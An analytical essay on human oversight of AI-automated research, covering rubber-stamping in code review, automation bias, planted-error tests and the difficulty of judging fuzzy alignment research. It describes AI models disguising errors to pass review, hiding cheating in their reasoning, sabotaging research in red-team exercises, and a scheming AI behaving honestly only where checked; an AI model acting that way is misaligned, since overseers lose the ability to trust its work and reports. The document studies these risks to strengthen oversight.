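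People can still test a system without understanding its inner workings by changing one thing and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it should. For example, they can corrupt some labels on purpose or withdraw permission for a line of work. Like planted errors, these tests cover only what somebody thought to try, so tracing helps people notice when the agents track something other than what the tests suggested. An AI that tracked perfectly would remove the need for that check, but the laboratory would still need tracing so that somebody can answer for the work.

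### Is the concept vague or unnecessary?

Critics have complained about the phrase "meaningful human control" almost since it appeared. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), observes that people often use it without saying whether the control is over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the concept still has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

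One possible reply, from Roff and Moyes, is that the word "meaningful" mainly marks a question that states still have to settle by negotiation. Another, from Sterz and colleagues, is that their conditions are intentionally vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. Both replies are reasonable for a general concept, but they are less useful to a laboratory that wants to know whether thirty seconds is enough. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much effectiveness a given context needs, so the laboratory has to set its own threshold and has an interest in setting it low.

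Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, goes further and doubts that Article 36's three elements add up to a distinct standard. She argues that the laws of war already require commanders to gather information about an attack, and that accountability comes after the event and doesn't affect how the system behaves. Requiring a positive human action for every attack does provide control, she says, but gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. Her point about accountability is the weakest, since people who expect to answer for an outcome have a reason to prevent it. Her point about information doesn't carry over to AI research, because it relies on the laws of war already protecting what meaningful human control is meant to protect. Her point about human action applies fully, because a laboratory that waits for a person to approve each step loses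 most of what it gained by automating.

Wood thinks meaningful control is worth having but that some definitions of it are a "ban in disguise". Requiring a human decision for each attack would rule out missile defences that must act faster than people can. He also rejects tracking as a condition. Suppose he can set his office thermostat only in the morning, and forgets that a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming that day. The thermostat can't respond to this reason for more heat. Wood says the thermostat is still under his control, and that he is at fault for forgetting.

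Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that tracking is a condition on people and machine together. They allow people to satisfy it by keeping a machine away from situations it can't handle, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. Wood's positive proposal is similar. He holds that a system extends its user's will if the user knows it well enough to foresee what it may do, and limits this beforehand by choosing the place, time and permitted targets. An anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer may be acceptable in a desert and unacceptable near a building site. This kind of control requires people to control the rules the machine follows, but not to watch it follow them.

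This reverses the verdict on the directors. On Wood's view, people who defer to a machine's recommendations offload their will onto it, even if they formally make every final choice. The approver defers in this way. The planner sets the rules, so he could in principle have meaningful control.

Whether a person has meaningful control over AI research depends on how well they can foresee its outcomes. A commander knows roughly what an anti-tank weapon will do in a desert, but people commission research because they don't know what it will find, and each finding changes what the agents do next. Wood excludes weapons that go on learning after deployment, because his argument assumes that people keep ultimate control over the program. A research programme whose agents revise their methods as they go, or help to train their successors, seems closer to the weapons he excludes than to those his argument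 covers.

### From single decisions to a research programme

Some of the conditions apply unchanged to a research programme. Directors still need options that make a real difference, enough attention to use them, and intentions that fit the role, and somebody must be able to detect failures. The rule that the same person must have both understanding and responsibility matters even more in a large laboratory, where it is easy for engineers to understand the agents while executives are responsible for them.

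The demand for control over each individual attack needs the most rewording to fit AI research. An attack has a target, a beginning and an end, but a research result may do no harm until thirty later experiments rely on it, and most results lead nowhere. Human decisions matter most when other work is about to build on a result or when a step is hard to undo. Trabucco similarly looks for human judgment in the design of weapons and the planning of operations, as well as at the moment of attack. For a laboratory, this would mean looking at how people design the agents and choose the questions, as well as whether they approve results.

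For a programme, intervening in time means acting before so much depends on a result that withdrawing it becomes impractical. A stop button is not enough on its own, because faulty results stay in use after the agents stop. Article 14 refers to bringing a system to a halt in a safe state, and for a programme that must include knowing which results to withdraw.

Tracking has to hold over time, including when human staff or AI agents are replaced. If next year's agents replace this year's, people can infer little about the new ones from evidence that the old ones responded to people's reasons. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to pass corrigibility on to its successors. Meeting that requirement would help, but people would still have to test the new agents.

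Tracing requires at least one person who understands the system, but no single person understands a large programme in detail. A workable version would name, for each part that later work relies on, someone who can explain that part and is responsible for it, plus someone who understands how the parts depend on one another. This is weaker than the original condition because a fault can still arise from the combination of two parts, even if each has its own expert who understands it fully.

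Finally, epistemic access can no longer mean knowing about every result. The planner doesn't need most of what the approver sees, but he lacks a source of information that reaches him even when he isn't disappointed, such as an independent attempt to repeat the results that please him most.

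## How to tell that review has become rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining it well enough to find a reason to refuse. An approver who decides on 960 results a day may be doing this, but her speed doesn't prove it, because the results may be easy to judge. The test is whether she would have approved the same result if it had been faulty. If she would have, the laboratory learns nothing about the result from her approval.

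The fault in this test has to be one that a proper examination would have revealed, because some faults escape even careful experts. The result can also differ by kind of fault. An engineer might reject every change that breaks the program but accept any change to a safety evaluation, in which case she is rubber-stamping the evaluation changes even though she does check that the program works.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether review has become rubber-stamping. Suppose that 5 per cent of the changes agents submit are faulty. One reviewer approves 99 per cent of the sound changes and 20 per cent of the faulty ones. Another rejects one change in twenty for untidy formatting, whether or not the change works. Both approve 95 per cent of what they see. But only about 1 per cent of the changes the first reviewer approves are faulty, compared with 5 per cent for the second, the same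 as with no review. The first reviewer's approval rate is 79 percentage points higher for sound work than for faulty work, while the second's is the same for both. Approval logs don't show this gap because they don't record which changes were faulty.

Researchers can measure how often people approve requests they should refuse if they know in advance which requests those are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), AI agents asked participants for permission to take actions that went beyond the agents' assigned task. Participants approved 40 per cent of these requests under one permission system, 46 per cent under another and 67 per cent under a third. The third group had written their own rules for the agent and saw only the requests that those rules referred back to them, so the study doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

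### Complacency and automation bias

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one cause of poor supervision in industrial plants. Automation leaves people to supervise the machine but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that applying this to code review is an analogy. More direct evidence comes from experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging.

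Besides the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes, there are two related problems of attention. Complacency means monitoring a machine less because it has been reliable, and automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. An engineer who stops opening an agent's changes after a month without trouble is complacent. One who opens a change, sees the agent's note that all tests pass, and looks no further shows automation bias. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention, and report both in experts and novices.

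Some inattention is reasonable, since most checks of a reliable machine find nothing. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. Haste makes people check less. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves agents' requests without much thought because they are "in a rush to deliver something". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately.

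*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how people check an agent's code. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In a billing task with a hidden fault, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone could find this fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

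Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 attempts, but in 23 they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 attempts they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't see what the evidence meant. Self-described advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

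These were small tasks with little at stake, and one participant said so. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly complains that most experiments in the field use artificial checking tasks. The catch rate also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the average mostly reflects which faults the researchers chose. The sequence of steps is more useful than the average because it shows that a reviewer can be busy throughout and still approve what she would have approved without looking.

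### Review in 224 organisations

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were paying less attention in public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Contributors to a GitHub project submit changes as "pull requests", which others can review before somebody merges them into the project. The study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations. It includes every accessible public project of 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects of 45 larger organisations. It compares January to March 2024, before coding agents left traces in the records, with October 2025 to June 2026. Contributors merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

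The researchers counted a pull request as AI-assisted if its labels, account name or branch name pointed to an AI tool. This method missed a lot of AI use but still identified 17 per cent of pull requests in the last quarter. They made a separate high-volume group of 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, whether or not those accounts showed signs of AI. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The comment rate is the number of human comments on specific lines per thousand lines changed in reviewed pull requests.

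| Group | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Reviewed, June 2026, projects weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 78% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI-assisted | None detected | 71% | 78% | None detected | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 44% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

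Review rates depend heavily on how one averages them across projects. If every pull request counts equally, people review AI-assisted work less than other work, and their review of the high-volume accounts has collapsed. But a few very busy projects can dominate those rates. If each project is instead weighted by its number of core contributors, the gap between AI-assisted and other work disappears. The collapse also disappears, with people reviewing 37 to 45 per cent of the high-volume accounts' work in early 2024 and 44 per cent in June 2026.

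By the monthly counts, people reviewed about 77 per cent of merged pull requests across all three groups in March 2024 and about 68 per cent in June 2026. But among the 332 projects active in every quarter of the study, the share went from 77 to 78 per cent. Established projects therefore kept up their reviewing, at least formally, and the overall decline comes from newer or less regularly active projects. Still, high-volume accounts merged about 6,240 pull requests without human review in June 2026, up from 386 in March 2024.

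The fall in comments per changed line is harder to explain away, since it also appears in the 332 steady projects. The rate had dropped to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level on AI-assisted work and to 46 per cent on work with no detected AI. In the latter group, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while the comments on it fell only from 1.45 to 1.10, so larger changes account for roughly two thirds of the fall in the rate. The line counts include files that a program generated, which reviewers reasonably skip. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, one comment per 600 lines suggests a lighter reading than one per 370.

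Comments also became scarcer on work without detected AI. Deference to AI could still explain part of this, because some of that work probably involved AI that left no trace. Reviewers with more code to get through also have less time for all of it. There may be more innocent explanations, such as better code that gives reviewers less to object to, or automated reviewers that get to the obvious problems first. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, but accept that such measures can't prove that understanding is poor. The data don't include the number of faults in each pull request, so they can't be used to distinguish inattention from better code.

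By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that human reviewers exchange 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Leading laboratories don't publish comparable records, so outsiders depend on what staff say. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam admits in a personal statement that he barely looks at raw code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he also writes there that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. His account of his own habits and his impression of his colleagues give an auditor good reason to look at OpenAI's review process, but they can't establish how many faults get through, since tests or other agents may catch what he doesn't read.

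### What time, comments and refusals can reveal

Very short review times are the easiest sign to interpret. Nobody can read a 2,000-line change in twenty seconds, so a reviewer who approves one that fast hasn't read it. Longer times are ambiguous. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but finding a fault also meant spending time fixing it.

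More time on the page doesn't guarantee a closer examination either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, by up to 60 per cent where the code was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely they were reading, stayed about the same. The study didn't measure whether they found more faults.

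A company may also shorten review times on purpose. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. They spent 5.5 per cent longer reviewing the changes because they felt responsible for checking the fixes as well. The team treated the extra time as a defect and collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, and the delay went away. This removed a second check on the fixes, though it may have been a sensible division of labour, since the change's author still saw each one. On a dashboard of review times, the loss of that check would look like an improvement.

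Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI output. Laboratories could use these records to check whether review time per item is falling. They concede that the software can't measure mental effort, which is the main difference between reading output and scrolling through it.

Comments are better evidence than time, because a specific comment shows that somebody engaged with the line. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research on three open-source projects in which participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release. A lack of comments is much harder to interpret, because approval without them is normal. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, only 20 to 26 per cent of merged pull requests outside the high-volume accounts had any human comment on a line.

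Comment counts are also easy to raise. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code each, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. A laboratory could raise its comment rate with the same rule without reviewers reading any more closely. AI can also raise the count. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which experts who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones.

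The Microsoft experiment also tested whether reviewers judge the author instead of the code. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings. But they rated identical code higher for quality, readability and security when the author had a senior title. The effect was modest, and the study doesn't report whether the title made reviewers miss more bugs. Still, a reviewer who relies on reputation is closer to approving work regardless of its content, and reviewers could favor a laboratory's most reliable agent in the same way as a senior engineer.

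Refusals are weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer may reject work only for untidy formatting. They become more useful if someone records the reason for each and whether it turned out to be right. For high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run, Chan and colleagues would ask staff whether they adopted an AI's recommendation without significant modification, and what oversight they exercised over it. A long series of unmodified recommendations is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since the AI may have been right each time. Staff also have some incentive to understate how much they relied on it.

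Faults found after approval are more direct evidence of whether the review worked. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a laboratory randomly samples AI-generated code, analyses and training logs. For each item, it records what review the item received, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, before the work went into use, or only afterwards. The hurried reviewers who caught 60 of 300 errors logged only those 60. A retrospective would have revealed some of the 240 they missed.

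Tracking how often reviewed work later proves defective takes time, and it works better for code than for research, where people may disagree for years about whether something is a defect. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can also mislead, because people tend to review what they already consider risky. If 3 per cent of both kinds later prove defective, review may have achieved nothing, or it may have brought unusually risky work down to the ordinary defect rate. A laboratory can find out which by choosing at random which items get a full review. Even then, it counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds, so it would record a mislabelled dataset as sound if the dataset never caused visible trouble.

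### Planting errors on purpose

Planting errors comes closest to showing whether a reviewer would have rejected an analysis if it had been faulty. A laboratory takes analyses it has already verified, makes a faulty copy of each, and randomly puts either the sound or the faulty version into a reviewer's ordinary queue. The difference between the approval rates for sound and faulty versions measures how much the reviewer's approval depends on the quality of the work, which is how the two reviewers with identical logs differed. The sound versions are necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

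Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment that put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a test with nine planted errors in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

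These reviewers weren't rubber-stamping in the strict sense, because a reviewer needs to notice only one serious error to reject a paper. If she has an independent 29 per cent chance of noticing each error, she will notice at least one 95 per cent of the time in a paper with nine errors, but only 29 per cent of the time in a paper with one. A test that plants many errors in each item therefore makes review look like a better safeguard than it is, so a laboratory should plant only one error per item.

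Where reviewers look also matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that an AI reviewer had reported there, although the problem, if real, undermined the paper's core data. A reviewer who never opens the code will miss any error that doesn't show in the text. Planting an error in the code, rather than in the text, would reveal whether reviewers look there.

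Such tests are still uncommon. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review, only two of which used manuscripts with added errors. A laboratory would also need to plant a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, a test with 20 planted errors has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 30 or 50 per cent. With 200 planted errors, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Someone must also keep track of every planted error and remove it before other work builds on it.

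Reviewers who know about the test may behave differently. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the rise, but a laboratory that announces its tests could be measuring how people review when they expect a test. The laboratory may want the extra alertness for its own sake, if it lasts. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

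Chan and colleagues extend the idea from errors to sabotage. In their "oversight red-teaming", a laboratory instructs an AI to subvert research in a protected copy of its systems, for instance by manipulating test results or inserting a hidden weakness. The laboratory then reports the percentage of these actions that its oversight catches. The exercise can't measure how often an AI would attempt sabotage unprompted. Bodkin and colleagues object that, as described, it mainly tests automated monitors, not people. A laboratory could meet that objection by recording whether a monitor or a person caught each action. Otherwise, if the monitors stop 95 of 100 attempts and people approve the other five, the laboratory can report a detection rate of 95 per cent even though its human reviewers caught nothing.

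## Why careful reviewers still miss errors in AI research

A reviewer who has an afternoon for each analysis and wants to find its faults can still approve a bad one because she doesn't recognise what is wrong with it. Extra time helps only if she would eventually see the problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a few participants had the evidence of the hidden fault and still missed it, even though the tasks were short and had a right answer. On some research questions, experts can study all the evidence and keep making the same mistake.

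*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, builds its argument on questions of this kind. The paper calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Fuzziness alone causes little trouble. Anyone can tell whether a picture has been correctly labelled as a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it a picture of one. The more serious problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, which the paper calls hard to supervise. Asking more people doesn't help much with these tasks, because shared mistakes don't cancel out the way random ones tend to.

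Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Physicists eventually gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake even after decades because they could keep running experiments. Alignment researchers may not have that chance. If they wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

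Two tasks that are hard to supervise matter most in the argument. The first is deciding what an experiment reveals about the AI that people worry about. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge how well the results apply to the advanced AI. The second is combining many results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with honest mistakes, and assume throughout that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

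### Why AI errors may be harder to see

Human researchers also make systematic errors on these fuzzy tasks, so the argument needs reasons to expect worse from AI. The first is that review selects for subtle errors. Suppose a body of AI research contains 500 conspicuous errors and 500 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the conspicuous errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. She removes 450 + 50 = 500 errors, and 450 of the 500 that remain are subtle. An equally skilled colleague who then reviews the same work catches 45 errors of each kind, which is only 18 per cent of what is left.

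Training can do the same thing before any reviewer sees the work. If people reward an AI for research that looks right to them, it will learn to avoid each kind of error roughly as often as people catch that kind. Its new work might then start with 50 conspicuous errors and 450 subtle ones, and the first reviewer would catch 18 per cent of them instead of half, even though she is as skilled as before.

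This may still be an improvement, since in this example 410 errors now get past her, down from 500. The outcome is worse only if the AI learns to disguise errors instead of avoiding them. If it turned all 1,000 into subtle ones, 900 would get through. Much of the argument depends on which of these happens, and there is little direct evidence. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against the bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid its cheating but didn't remove it. That experiment dealt with a model's reasoning, not with research reports, so it shows only that disguise is possible. Reviewers would have trouble telling from their own records whether the AI was avoiding errors or disguising them, because in both cases they catch fewer errors and the work seems to have improved.

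Second, AI may make errors unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can read. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer probably wouldn't look for it. The file name is easy to fix once someone points it out. Subtler leaks would be harder to find, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice.

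The third is that a solution may rest on arguments people can't follow at all, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that an AI learned from enormous amounts of data. This seems the least insidious of the four, because a reviewer who can't follow an argument usually knows it and can refuse to approve the work. But she will also refuse correct solutions, and a laboratory in a hurry may not accept that for long.

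The last reason is that checkers' mistakes are correlated. If ten checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten miss exactly the same errors, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with one checker, so running the other nine wastes computing power.

Copies of one AI model will probably fall in between, because two runs of a model don't always go the same way. Suppose every copy misses the same 5 per cent of errors, and each misses another 15 per cent independently of the others. One copy would miss 20 per cent and two together about 7 per cent, but ten would still miss about 5 per cent, and so would a thousand. How much a laboratory gains from having AI check AI depends on the size of that shared portion, which Bowkis and colleagues don't measure. They argue that it exists because agents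 share weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), data and training methods. Human reviewers also have shared blind spots, as the aether shows, but their brains aren't identical.

### How correct results add up to a wrong conclusion

Correlated evidence can mislead people even if every piece of research is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. I use invented numbers below to illustrate how much this can matter.

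Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is still a 20 per cent chance that the theory all ten papers rely on is wrong, in which case the results are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 50, or about 10 per cent. The first estimate was too low by a factor of about a hundred, yet a reviewer who checked all ten papers line by line would have found nothing to correct.

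One good test of the theory could change the 10 per cent a great deal, whereas another ten papers that use the same theory would barely change it. In practice, it is hard to know which assumptions the papers share. Reviewers can easily spot two papers that use the same technique, but some dependences appear only in larger groups of papers. A new ability in the AI can also make many results fail together. If the AI learned to interfere with its own training, for instance, the results of every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

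A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers to keep the dependences manageable, but if an agent picks them, people are trusting the agent's judgement of what matters. Safety engineers in other fields map which pieces of evidence depend on which, and Bowkis and colleagues think this may help. Making such a map would at least require someone to write down the shared assumptions.

The problem also carries over from one generation of AI to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps to assess its successor. The researchers also expect agents to start designing the measures people use to judge alignment research. A flaw in such a measure would affect everything that later agents optimise for it.

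### How well experts and AI judge safety research

Researchers can't measure how often experts misjudge a fuzzy question without knowing the right answer, so they measure how often experts agree instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four of the ten scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

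Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, when researchers felt strongly confident in a judgement, members of the other pair agreed with it 68 per cent of the time. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time, but these were the easy cases, and agreement on ordinary proposals was much lower.

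AI models had to predict which proposal the researchers preferred. In August 2026 they scored between about 41 and 60 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most of the scores could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

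Some of the weakness may be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE*'s comparison of models with people because the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. A co-author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so haste may explain part of the disagreement.

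Lack of time can't explain all of the disagreement between researchers. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23 per cent of cases, someone had misread the proposal or both researchers found the text confusing, and slower reading would presumably help. More time wouldn't settle two other kinds of disagreement. In another 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to other settings or how future AIs would behave. In 21 per cent, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

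Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness. A model that scored 100 per cent on *TASTE* would have learned to predict the judgements of a small group of people, including any blind spots they share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two tests with known answers. Non-experts could judge work that experts can already assess reliably, or agents could attempt finished research projects whose results came out after the models' training data ends. Neither test quite reproduces the situation that worries them, in which even the best available experts are wrong.

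### Judging the work or the process behind it

People often trust work they can't judge because they know something about how it was produced. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two kinds of evidence. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that Bob could invent a story like it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent, because he could more easily have invented it.

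A review process that works for human colleagues may fail for AI. An employer's code review may catch innocent bugs and miss the ones an employee has hidden on purpose, but it is still good enough if the employer has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Ten years of working together can easily provide that reason. People have much less evidence about whether to trust a model released last month, so they need to be better at judging its output, which is also getting harder to judge.

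Carlsmith proposes studying how AI behaves to gather evidence about whether to trust work that people can't check. For example, if people can check physics problems at the first and second levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third. They can also try to look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. However, a scheming AI could make the behavioural evidence misleading by doing honest work wherever it knows that people can check.

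Bowkis and colleagues doubt this goes far enough, even with an honest AI. Suppose people want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests because those predictions are easy to check. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI learns to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill carried over to designing experiments, people would have to judge the new experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place.

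Carlsmith accepts that people are poor at judging what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where nobody can run an experiment or check a proof in time and researchers mainly have to think and argue. But he points out that much of alignment research is experimental, and that scientists have a good record of judging experiments. He proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. For instance, AI could help physicists from other specialities reconstruct recent string theory results that were left out of its training data, and the published results would show whether the help worked.

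The two positions are closer than they sound, since Carlsmith also says that combining the evidence into an assessment of risk is partly conceptual. They differ mainly on how much conceptual work remains after the experiments, and on whether people can do it themselves. Planted errors could measure how reliably reviewers check the experimental part. The same test wouldn't work for the final judgement of risk, because nobody has a verified judgement to plant an error in.

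### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the hardest case for the argument, because people can now know that an AI's result is correct without following it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts wrote about it that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), as did Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026). The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of steps needed to walk along the edges from one corner to another never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces n and the number of dimensions d, such as n²d + 3n. The disproof shows that no polynomial is always large enough.

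The proof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. To use it, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small core program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean rejects subtle errors just as it rejects conspicuous ones. It would also have rejected the sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October, if someone had run those arguments through it. The result doesn't depend on whether the steps look strange to a mathematician, whether the AI was trained on human approval, or whether a hundred copies of it share a blind spot. All four reasons for expecting hidden errors are therefore much weaker for this proof.

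People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. The original Hirsch conjecture proposed a bound of n − d steps for a shape with n faces in d dimensions, and Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. If the formal statement had ruled out only that bound, Lean would still have accepted the proof, but the result would not have been new. Someone must also check that the proof adds no extra assumptions. This takes far less reading than the proof does, but it requires a person who understands the subject. Lean also doesn't establish how useful the result is. The simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems, moves along the edges of such shapes, and it usually works well in practice whatever the worst case.

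Little alignment research could take this form directly. To prove that an AI isn't scheming, researchers would need formal definitions of scheming, the AI, and the situations it will meet. Lean could then verify the reasoning, but people would still have to judge whether the definition of scheming was right. Carlsmith counts attempts to define such notions formally as conceptual research, the kind people are worst at evaluating.

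Checks that fall short of proof cover much more. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, by the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026), lists safety problems with a numerical result that anyone can verify, such as making models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules and finding what somebody has deliberately hidden in a model. People could give such problems even to an AI they don't trust, at least where the number is hard to fake. But a correct number can still mislead, as Anthropic found when its agents' high-scoring method didn't carry over cleanly to larger models. One of frmsaul's examples of a problem that is hard to turn into a number is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People still have to judge that, and to decide which numbers are worth improving.

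## Who chooses the research questions

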